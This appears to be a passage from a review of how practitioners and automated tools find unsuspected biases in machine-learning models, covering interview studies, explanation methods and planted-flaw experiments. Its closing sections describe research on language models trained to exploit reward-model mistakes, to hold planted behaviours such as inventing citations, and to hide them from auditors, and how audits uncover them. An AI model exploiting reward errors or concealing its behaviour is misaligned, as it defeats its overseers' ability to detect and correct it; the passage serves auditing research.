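Interviewees often said that their teams discovered serious problems only through customer complaints or bad press. One software engineer asked how a team could know "the unknowns that you're being unfair towards", and said the only way was to release the model and see whether "someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that, despite running user studies, their teams often found serious problems only after release. A researcher who worked on chatbots said that such studies had only eight or ten participants at a time, too few to represent everybody.

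When asked whether their team had ever found a possible fairness problem, 49% of respondents said yes. Of the others, about 80% suspected that their products might have undetected problems, and 55% thought such problems probably or definitely existed.

Interviewees worried about their teams' blind spots. A technical director said that people think first of ethnicity and gender, but that the groups that matter depend on the task. For software that marks essays, the important distinction might be whether the writer is a native speaker. Blind spots can also make a known problem harder to fix. Customers complained that captioning software misidentified major celebrities from some countries, but a developer on the team did not know what Taiwanese celebrities looked like, so could not simply add photographs of them.

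Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had attracted bad publicity, and think their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. A typical team may therefore know less about the biases in its products. Selecting teams this way probably also exaggerates the role of complaints and news stories, since some of the teams were in the study because of them.

### Explanation tools in daily work

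Practitioners could build up experience by using explanations on every model they release, but interviews suggest that few do. Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) interviewed 42 practitioners for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, and only one reported using explanation techniques in production to make a system more trustworthy. Others said the results made no sense or were hard to explain to people without technical training. One had seen a positive Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates, for a feature that should have lowered the prediction.

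That practitioner doubted the tool because of the wrong sign. But the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data also first appeared as a wrong sign. People who discard explanations that look wrong will discard some that accurately show a bias, as the experts who blamed SHAP for faults in the Titanic model may have done.

Some of practitioners' distrust of explanation methods is justified. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. Many had tried SHAP or LIME, which both explain single predictions, and were generally uneasy about them. One said LIME gave very different results on each run. These complaints fit the mathematical limits on feature attribution.

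In *AI Transparency in Practice*, a report for Mozilla, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) studied 59 people who work on making AI systems transparent. Of the 19 who answered a question about trust, none fully trusted explanations of model behaviour, and 63% distrusted them. This is a small sample of specialists, but their scepticism contrasts with the trust that Kaur and colleagues observed. This may be because people lose faith in explanations after trying them on their own models.

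Better tools might help. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool based on research into how people explain things to each other. Most of the ten practitioners who tried it could use it to answer questions, although some struggled with background concepts such as how common each outcome was to begin with. The researchers concluded that even experienced practitioners need good tutorials. Answering questions with a tool is also easier than noticing a fault nobody has asked about.

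### Where the inexperience comes from

The evidence suggests several reasons why practitioners do not know which biases to look for. None of these studies tested whether practitioners found more biases once one of the possible causes was removed, so the evidence can only make some reasons more plausible than others.

**A lack of practice with readable models is probably not the main reason practitioners do not know what to look for.** Developers who could not see what their most accurate models had learned had no chance to become familiar with the usual mistakes, and one of the 11 data scientists had never worked with anything else that displayed a model in this way. But developers have long had some models they could read, since statisticians were publishing work on GAMs in the 1980s and simple linear models are older still. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people's experience of machine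 learning significantly predicted how accurately they read the plots, but their self-rated familiarity with GAMs, SHAP or interpretability in general did not. Self-ratings are a crude measure, but if a lack of practice were the main problem, people who had worked with readable models should have done clearly better.

People learn from mistakes they hear about. An ordinary software bug crashes a program or gives an obviously wrong answer, but a bias that is also in the test data does neither. A developer who releases a model with such a bias therefore sees the same good test results as one who releases a sound model. This explains why the teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed relied so heavily on complaints.

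Complaints make up for the missing signal only when users can see the fault. Anyone who recognises a celebrity can see that a caption has the wrong name, but a rejected loan applicant sees only one decision and cannot tell that the lender's model is more likely to reject applications made after midnight. Developers will therefore gain experience of conspicuous biases but very little of statistical ones, which are visible only across many decisions.

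This cause fits the evidence best, but it cannot explain everything, because most of the participants who saw the spike at age 38 explained it away or ignored it.

**Different people hold the technical and the practical knowledge.** Hong and colleagues distinguish model "builders", such as data scientists, from "breakers", who know enough about the subject to say where a model goes wrong. Breakers include doctors, business analysts, product managers and legal auditors, and many have no training in machine learning. Builders said they often could not tell what these colleagues did not know. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky heard that subject experts often do not admit when they have failed to understand an explanation, so they ask no questions and the developers get no useful feedback.

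This division is decisive for some biases, such as the asthma pattern. But 10 of the 11 data scientists did not remark that "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" mean the same thing, and they did not need a subject expert to catch that fault or the spike at 38.

Team members with similar backgrounds are likely to imagine similar problems and share blind spots. One example is the developer who could not recognise Taiwanese celebrities. Holstein and colleagues think that hiring more diverse teams may help but will not be enough for products used worldwide. They did not compare diverse teams with uniform ones, so their interviews cannot show how much difference diversity makes.

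Blind spots are also hard to tell apart from a lack of effort, because a team that never looks for a bias and a team that cannot imagine it will both report finding nothing. Only 21% of the survey respondents said that their team gave fairness a high priority, while 36% said it gave fairness no priority.

Even a team that knows about a problem may leave it alone. For *Trustworthy AI in practice*, Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) questioned 34 practitioners about problems of fairness, transparency, privacy and security. Half said their team had found a problem and not fixed it. Of the 12 whose reasons the paper reports, seven said the solution would have taken too long and six said it would probably have made the system perform worse. None gave not knowing what to do as a reason. Teams that expect to leave problems unfixed have little reason to look for more.

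**Faults differ from one dataset to the next.** A product manager told Holstein and colleagues that teams in the same field had tried to compare notes, but each problem had its own nuances and the teams did not arrive at a list of best practices. For example, someone who knows that a pneumonia database recorded normal heart rates as zero would still not know where to look for faults in a lender's records.

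However, the same general kinds of fault recur across datasets. Kaur and colleagues identified six common problems from only six interviews, and these matched earlier research on the pitfalls of machine learning. Filling in missing values with the average can distort almost any dataset by creating a spike at that average, such as age 38 in one dataset or a particular income in another. Effective treatment made sick patients appear to be at low risk in several hospital datasets. A practitioner who has seen a kind of fault before knows what to suspect, but still has to find out whether and where it occurs in new data.

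### Building experience and borrowing it

If the same kinds of fault recur, practitioners can learn about them from each other, and they say they want to. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 67% of those asked thought tools for sharing knowledge of fairness problems between teams would be very or extremely useful. Practitioners who responded to Baldassarre and colleagues highly rated the idea of a "knowledge book" that matches problems with solutions.

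Such a book can contain only what somebody has noticed. Côté and colleagues used their interviews to list 18 quality problems that recur in machine learning systems, including unreliable data suppliers, missing documentation, and data that drift away from what the model learned. The list has no separate entry for treating a group of people unfairly or for relying on a spurious signal, so a developer could check for all 18 problems and still release the asthma model. The practitioners' own systems may still have had such faults.

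A list can catch more faults if it describes what they look like instead of naming the features they affect. The automated tests for sudden jumps in a GAM's curves, for example, would probably have flagged the spike at 38. Someone would then have had to decide whether the spike was a mistake, and most of the 11 data scientists failed at that step.

Subject experts can help with that decision. A doctor who builds hospital models told Hong and colleagues about meetings held about every three weeks to exchange feedback on the models. Such meetings give doctors a chance to catch errors like the asthma rule. In finance, data scientists ask business analysts which features make sense before training a model.

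How useful domain experts are depends on what the data scientists show them. A doctor who sees only accuracy figures has nothing to object to. A ranking of the most important features may not help either, since one consultant said that the top features are usually banal and the interesting ones come fifth or sixth. None of the interview studies counted how many faults were caught or missed in meetings between data scientists and domain experts.

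Ordinary users could supply knowledge that developers and subject experts lack. They are numerous and have varied backgrounds. Plenty of people in Taiwan, for example, could have corrected the celebrity captions. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which everyday users found harms that audits had missed. Some organisations also offer "bias bounties", which are rewards for reporting a bias.

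The atlas, published in November 2026, is a large attempt to combine automated searching with public judgement. The researchers took a list of daily activities from a US government survey, covering everything from shopping to childcare. For each activity, the language model GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options. The same model then played 20 invented people from each racial, gender or political group and chose between the options. The researchers measured

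gap = highest share choosing an option in any group − lowest share in any group

The researchers kept 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In one, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. Few experts would have listed that as a bias to test. When the researchers repeated 306 of the scenarios with two other companies' models, the groups ranked in broadly the same order more than 90% of the time.

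The total of 506 does not measure how common such biases are, because the program rewrote a scenario up to three times if the groups made similar choices. The search covered a wide range of situations but was limited to three attributes, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

The public did not discover any of these biases either. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 US adults pairs of scenarios from the set of 306 and asked which deserved review first, collecting 8,010 choices. Two people given the same pair picked the same scenario 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The combined choices did show some order, with 70 scenarios ranking clearly above or below the average, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

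Besides considering the size of the gap, the crowd gave priority to scenarios with high stakes, such as those concerning health, and to those where every member of a group made the same choice. They also judged the results against their own stereotypes. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem scared of everyone, while another thought it matched how women behave. A third rejected a different result, in which men called their children's caregivers more often than women did, because the participant believed women are more attentive.

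A crowd can therefore miss a stereotype that most people share as easily as a team of developers can. The crowd gave scenarios about gender the lowest priority overall, even when the differences were extreme. In one scenario, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. The crowd ranked it 276th out of 306, and one participant said it "actually seems believable".

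## Experiments with planted flaws: can explanations reveal a bias nobody suspects?

Kaur and colleagues could count the faults their data scientists missed because they had planted those faults in the data themselves. Researchers can test explanation methods similarly by training a bias into a model, confirming that the model relies on it, and checking whether an explanation would lead someone to it. Case reports cannot provide this check, because nobody has a complete list of the biases in an ordinary model.

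The people searching for a planted flaw must not know what it is, or the experiment only tests whether they can confirm a suspicion. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) note in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* that explanations have often identified signals that researchers already knew of or suspected, but seem less effective at identifying unexpected ones. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

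### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues used three sets of images: X-rays of children's hands, sorted by doctors into five stages of growth; X-rays of knees with five grades of arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they altered the training images of one class. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag, "MGH", onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added a pair of vertical stripes or slightly blurred the background. People can easily see the tag and the stripes but are likely to overlook the blur.

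Training on altered images does not guarantee that a network will rely on the alteration, so the researchers measured this with a spurious score:

spurious score = images that switch to the altered class when the signal is added / images without the signal that the model puts in other classes

Suppose a network puts 1,000 untagged X-rays in classes other than "pre-puberty". If 900 of them switch to "pre-puberty" once they carry the tag, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals in every class.

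Anyone who suspects the tag could calculate this score and would not need an explanation, so the experiment matters most for testers who do not suspect it.

### Heatmaps

Adebayo and colleagues tested four feature attribution methods, which produce heatmaps when the input is an image:

- The input gradient measures how much the score for a class changes when one pixel changes slightly.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradients for 50 copies of the image with random noise added, which removes some of the speckle.
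- Integrated Gradients starts from a black image, turns it gradually into the real one, and adds up the gradients along the way.
- Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network like the input gradient, but discards negative values at each step.

The researchers knew where the tag was, so they knew what a perfect heatmap would highlight. They made three comparisons using SSIM, a measure of how alike two images look, on which identical images score 1. As a rule of thumb, they counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

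The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's heatmap for a tagged image with the perfect heatmap, so a high score is good. The cause-for-concern measure compares the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal model for the same untagged image. A high score is bad because the spurious model's heatmap looks normal and would not alert anyone. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps for a tagged image. A high score is also bad because the normal model looks as if it relies on the tag.

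These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Measure | Tag: gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

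All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but none worked well for the blur. Even a tester who already suspected a blurred background would have got little help from the heatmaps.

False alarms were a problem even for the tag. The researchers also compared normal models' heatmaps with the perfect heatmap for a spurious model. For dog photographs with a tag, input gradients from normal models scored 0.76 on this comparison and those from spurious models scored 0.71, so someone who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which model used it. Lapuschkin and colleagues were therefore right to edit their horse photographs before they blamed the copyright tag.

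Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag. Guided backpropagation's score of 0.75 supports this. The other three methods scored below 0.4, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule, so learning the tag may have changed those heatmaps considerably. But an engineer has only one model and nothing to compare it with, and a heatmap of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight a tag that isn't there.

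The measure also assumes that the engineer sees only untagged images. But test data often share the training data's misleading patterns, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes, so an engineer who looked through enough heatmaps might come across the tag by chance.

### Concept activation

Heatmaps point to pixels, but a person may want to know whether a network uses an idea such as "hospital tag" or "wrist bone". Adebayo and colleagues tested a method for this called TCAV. The user collects images that show the concept and others that do not, and runs them all through the network. A simple linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets apart from the numbers in one of the network's hidden layers. Its weights give a direction in which those numbers move when the concept is present. The method then measures whether moving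 in that direction raises the score for a class:

sensitivity = (gradient of the class score with respect to the hidden numbers) · (concept direction)

For example, suppose a hidden layer has only two numbers, and the direction for "tag" is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for "pre-puberty" is (2, 1), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so a small step in the tag direction raises the score for that class. If the gradient is (0.8, −0.6), the sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the same step does not affect the score, even though the network still represents the tag.

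For the hand X-rays, the researchers tested the planted signals and six regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. They trained the linear classifier 100 times to guard against chance results. When they tested for the tag or the stripes by name, the method detected them and was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. It was less reliable at detecting the blur, even when they tested for it.

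A comparison using only the six medical concepts showed no statistically significant difference between spurious and normal models. An engineer who tested every concept a radiologist would suggest could therefore miss the tag.

Some methods propose concepts automatically, for example by cutting images into segments. Adebayo and colleagues also tried this, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they examined and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

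### Training-point ranking

The third approach explains a prediction by listing the training images that affected it most. Influence functions estimate how much the error on one test image would change if a particular training image counted for slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of the test image's error)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the training image's error)

Here the gradients measure how each error changes with each weight, and H describes how the average training error curves around the trained weights. Roughly, two images influence each other strongly if they would shift the weights in the same direction. Because the calculation is computationally demanding and unreliable for deep networks, the researchers applied it to a simpler linear model that imitated the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

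When a tester chose a tagged image, more of the top-ranked training images for a spurious model also had tags. The tester still had to choose such an image and notice what the results had in common.

One common check on these rankings misleadingly favored spurious models over normal ones. The check counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, on the theory that a sound model should learn about young children's hands from other young children's hands. Every tagged training image was in the same class, so relying on the tag made the ranking look more sensible.

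### Two hundred people, half of them warned

Similarity scores cannot establish what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

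| What participants saw | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no method led people to reject the spurious model. With one, only concept activation did, and only for visible signals.

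The explanations did have some effect on people who had not been warned. Their median rating for the spurious model was 3 with any of the explanations, compared with 4 when they saw only predictions. With heatmaps and concept activation, their median rating was also a point lower for the spurious model than for the normal one. These participants may have sensed that something was wrong, but a company would not hold back a model because of a neutral rating. The median also doesn't show how many participants identified the flaw.

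### Information that a person cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to the way Adebayo and colleagues measured explanations. Cardozo's team built an artificial explanation method whose heatmaps were pure noise, and it scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, where a perfect method scores 1.000. The measures also use different units for heatmaps, concepts and training images, so their scores are not comparable across the three.

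They replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on labelled explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, then tested it on explanations from the other 60 networks. If the explanations contain no information about the flaw, the classifier can only guess and will be right 50% of the time.

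The method has a basis in information theory. If the two sets of explanations are equally common, the classifier's lowest possible average loss, in bits, is

lowest average loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if spurious and normal networks produce the same explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. The average loss proved hard to estimate in practice, so Cardozo and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy:

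| Images and planted signal | Heatmaps | Training-point ranking | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

All of these figures are above 50%. For the 3D shapes, heatmaps revealed the flaw at least 98% of the time, even when the image had no planted signal and came from a class that never had one. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in such heatmaps that would alert a person to the flaw.

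The two papers are compatible because an explanation, like a model's weights, can contain information about a flaw in a form that people cannot use.

The classifier was also trained on labelled explanations from 140 networks, half of which had the exact flaw it was meant to detect. An engineer looking for an unsuspected flaw would not have such examples. A developer could build a similar detector for a common fault, such as reliance on text in the corner of an image. But Cardozo and colleagues trained a new set of networks for each signal, and their results do not establish whether a detector trained on squares would detect a model's reliance on stripes.

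*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network whose training photographs of sheep had a red square in the corner. It often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A standard heatmap of one of these errors could not show the square, because the misclassified photograph did not contain it. Tracing the error back to the most influential training image, and then to the pixels in that image, led to the square. But this search had to start from a visible mistake.

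### Clear models and missed errors

Replacing post hoc explanations with a model people can read does not always help them correct its mistakes. In the apartment-pricing experiment that Vaughan and Wallach describe, seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting a large mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports this experiment and three others, with 3,800 participants in total. The later experiments were used to find out why the visible weights had this effect.

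The mistake came from a weight that added $350,000 for every bathroom, which made the model's price for a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high. The second experiment scaled prices down to typical US levels, in case New York prices had confused people, but showing people the weights had the same effect.

In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and visible weights made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted earlier participants from the apartment's odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the price if they did not see the message, but not significantly worse if they did.

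A program that detects unusual cases could produce such warnings without anyone knowing what is wrong with the model. The warnings would help with unusual apartments, but not with a bias that affects ordinary cases.

Because the researchers could read the model, they saw its large weight on bathrooms, realised that it would distort the predicted prices of apartments with too many of them, and designed their test cases accordingly. Readable weights helped people who were looking for a weakness and had time to think about it, but hindered people who had to price one apartment after another.

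Poor explanations can also be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants tried to predict an image classifier's decisions. Some saw maps that marked whatever stood out visually in the image but contained no information about the classifier, and they did worse than participants who saw no explanation.

### Direct bias and bias through a proxy

People may more easily recognise a flaw that involves a familiar kind of discrimination. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, planted a bias against women in models that predict whether borrowers will repay on time. They started with about 14,000 real loans and gave each borrower an invented gender, so that women appeared to repay less often. One type of model used gender directly, while another used the borrower's university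 and learned to rate graduates of women's colleges as less likely to repay on time.

The 350 participants each judged ten applicants with a model's help. The model predicted that 40% of the women and 60% of the men would repay on time:

parity = women's approval rate / men's approval rate = 40% / 60% ≈ 0.67

Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. When the model used gender, the chart lowered their rating of its fairness by 0.89 points, a clear effect. When the model used university, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. The chart showed the penalty for a women's college, but to recognise the bias, participants had to know that it was a women's college and realise that the penalty disadvantaged women. They also did not see the applicants' gender in this condition, so they could not compare men with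 women.

Noticing the direct bias did not make people's decisions fairer. With the chart, parity fell by 0.13 when the model used gender and by 0.10 when it used university, because participants approved fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people rationalise the model's predictions. Some participants used their own opinion of a college when they had no chart, while some who had it wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college.

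The researchers then told participants that the model approved women much less often than men, and told some of them which colleges were associated with women. Among people who had the charts and the university model, learning both facts lowered the fairness rating by 0.66 points and raised parity by 0.16. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who saw neither charts nor disclosures, so the disclosures mostly undid the harm from the charts. Even after the disclosures, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

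These disclosures require someone to have already measured the bias. If nobody suspects a bias, participants would have only the chart, which in this experiment failed to expose the proxy and made decisions less fair.

### Letting a program do the searching

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, a program searches for the planted flaw by forming hypotheses and testing them. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 image recognisers with planted preferences, such as one that detects birds best when they are on a beach. They told their agent, based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, what each recogniser was supposed to detect but not its preference. The agent generated and edited images, measured how the recogniser's scores changed and proposed a preference. It then created new images to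 test its proposal, and started again if the scores did not fit.

The agent's descriptions predicted the recognisers' behaviour better than those of earlier automated methods. It had more trouble when a recogniser had two preferences. It identified both in 80% of cases when the recogniser needed both at once, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. Language models have become much stronger since then, so such an agent may do better now.

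It was also less accurate when the planted preference went against expectations, as with an apron detector that responded better to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think the language model's assumptions limited the hypotheses it generated. An automated search can therefore miss biases too, and may miss the same kinds as the people whose writing the model was trained on.

Explanations can also work better when a program summarises many of them. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained sound classifiers on recordings in which, for example, applause always came with laughter. Classifiers learned a shortcut from four of the five planted combinations. The classifier for running water and other liquids, for instance, had learned to rely on women's speech, and its recall fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on recordings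 without that speech.

The researchers used an attribution method to extract the moments that mattered most to each decision. Six audio models described these moments in words, and a language model looked for descriptions that recurred across 30 recordings. Without a list of suspected biases, the program named laughter, male speech and speaking as concepts for three of the classifiers. For the fourth, which relied on wind, it reported only "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to the recordings to identify the wind. It reported no clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned to rely on the ticking clocks in its training data.

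The main weakness of concept activation is that somebody has to name the concept. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) addresses this by searching a vision model's internal representation for concepts that become more active when a training step corrects a missed case and less active when it corrects a false alarm. Concepts that really belong to the class show less of a difference between the two kinds of correction.

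These experiments tested programs, so they do not overturn the finding that people who have not been warned get little help from heatmaps. But they weaken the more general conclusion that explanations are useless for finding unknown signals. A search can find a signal that nobody listed if it has many explanations, a program to summarise them and a way to test the result. Such searches are still unreliable, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting spurious correlations as "a significant challenge for current interpretability methods".

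### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Experimenters plant strong flaws because they need to confirm that the model has learned them. Adebayo and colleagues accepted only spurious models that switched class more than 85% of the time when the planted signal was added. In the pneumonia data, asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, one modest effect among dozens. A method that finds a planted tag might miss an effect of that size, especially if the model spreads it over several correlated features.

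Li and colleagues built their flaws in directly instead of training a model to have them. They combined an object detector with a second detector for the preferred attribute, and reduced the score when the attribute was missing. This gave them precise control over the flaw, but a preference that a network learns from data may be less consistent and harder to describe in a sentence.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones because they may have no connection to the subject. Knowledge of dogs, for example, does not help anyone suspect a meaningless stripe on a photograph of a dog. But a doctor who sees that a model treats asthma as lowering a patient's risk has a reason to object. People's failure to find stripes therefore does not prove that experts would miss natural flaws in their own field.

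Experimenters can also plant only flaws they have thought of. Tags, stripes, backgrounds and gender are all familiar from earlier research, so a success rate on them cannot show how often explanations would reveal biases nobody has thought of, or how common such biases are.

Even the comparison models may have flaws that nobody planted. Bolaños and colleagues trained one applause classifier on recordings without laughter, and their program listed "crowd noise" and "beep" among its concepts. They found that 21 of the 30 recordings had labels related to crowds and 15 had labels related to music, which can sound like a beep when cut short. The classifier may have been using crowd noise, even though a strict scorer would count these reports as false alarms.

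Researchers can avoid artificial flaws by searching ordinary models, but then they lose the answer key. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose suspicious patterns in the training data of text classifiers, without telling it which patterns to look for. The classifiers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never", for example, is much more common in contradictions. The program wrote each pattern as a short test that a computer could run, and kept those that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. It then edited sentences to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning:

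effect = probability of the label after the edit − probability of the label before the edit

If removing the pattern clearly lowered the probability, the classifier had been relying on it. This test confirmed nine of ten patterns for the language model BERT and six for a related model, RoBERTa, so the two models had learned different shortcuts from the same data.

The patterns included two biases that researchers had already documented, reliance on negation and reliance on words that the two sentences share. Ravuru and Srivastava treat this as evidence that the method works, though the language model's training data may have described both biases. They cannot count the undocumented biases that the program misses, although they can confirm the ones it finds.

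## Blind searches for planted biases in language models

A chatbot can write anything, whereas the text classifiers that Ravuru and Srivastava searched could only choose between three labels. A bias towards one country or brand may affect a chatbot's answers only when somebody raises that subject. To test whether an auditor would discover such a bias, researchers plant one in a language model, then give the model to people or another AI program without revealing what they planted.

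### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The exercise builds on a common step in post-training. Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. They then adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them.

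The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. The planted flaw was therefore a general tendency to produce whatever the documents said reward models prefer. An auditor who noticed only that the model added chocolate to recipes could have mistaken the flaw for a bias about food.

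*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts an exercise in which four teams looked for a flaw in a model without knowing what it was. Three teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the flaw, a hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, as a customer would, and did not find it.

Searching the training data helped because it contained the documents about reward models. A team that noticed an odd habit in the model could search the data for the habit's subject and find those documents. Teams also questioned the model in unusual ways, for example by having it write the user's side of a conversation.

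Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, works on the model's hidden states, the same lists of numbers that linear probes read. Any one of these numbers, called activations, helps to represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few components, called features, from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ s₁ × feature 1 + s₂ × feature 2 + s₃ × feature 3 + …, where nearly every s is zero

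Because few features are active at once, many respond to a single recognisable theme. A person or program can name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, then check which named features are active when the model behaves oddly.

Only one team had restricted access, so its failure could be due to its skill or luck as well as its access. The same people can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer.

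### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start from scratch as often as researchers like. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with published weights. Several of the behaviours are biases, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Others are closer to misconduct, such as inventing citations. The researchers also trained every version not to disclose its behaviour when asked.

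The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each version with each tool, or 896 times per tool. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
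|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the next message as if it were the user. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. All three made a large difference only when a helper model generated a varied set of prompts for the auditor.

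These rates are generous, because a developer given ten guesses would still have to work out which one, if any, was right. The auditor also knew that there was a planted behaviour to find, much like the people whom Adebayo and colleagues warned about spurious signals. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) sets a stricter task on a model of this kind, in which the auditor must either make a single guess or conclude that the model has no hidden behaviour.

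Tools that inspect a model's internals did worse than the best forms of questioning. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. The most useful internal tools included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Honesty steering, which shifts a model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers, was counterproductive because the steered models often reported faults they did not have.

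Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Half of the versions had learned it from documents that described it, and half from example conversations. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

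Nobody knows which group a real hidden bias would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their narrow training may leave clearer traces than a bias that develops gradually during ordinary training. If so, real biases would be harder to find. But they used an auditor that was weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

### Evidence that the auditor did not use

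Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence of a bias without making the auditor more likely to find the bias. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs where the auditor had the text completion tool but no helper, it never used the tool. When it used prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

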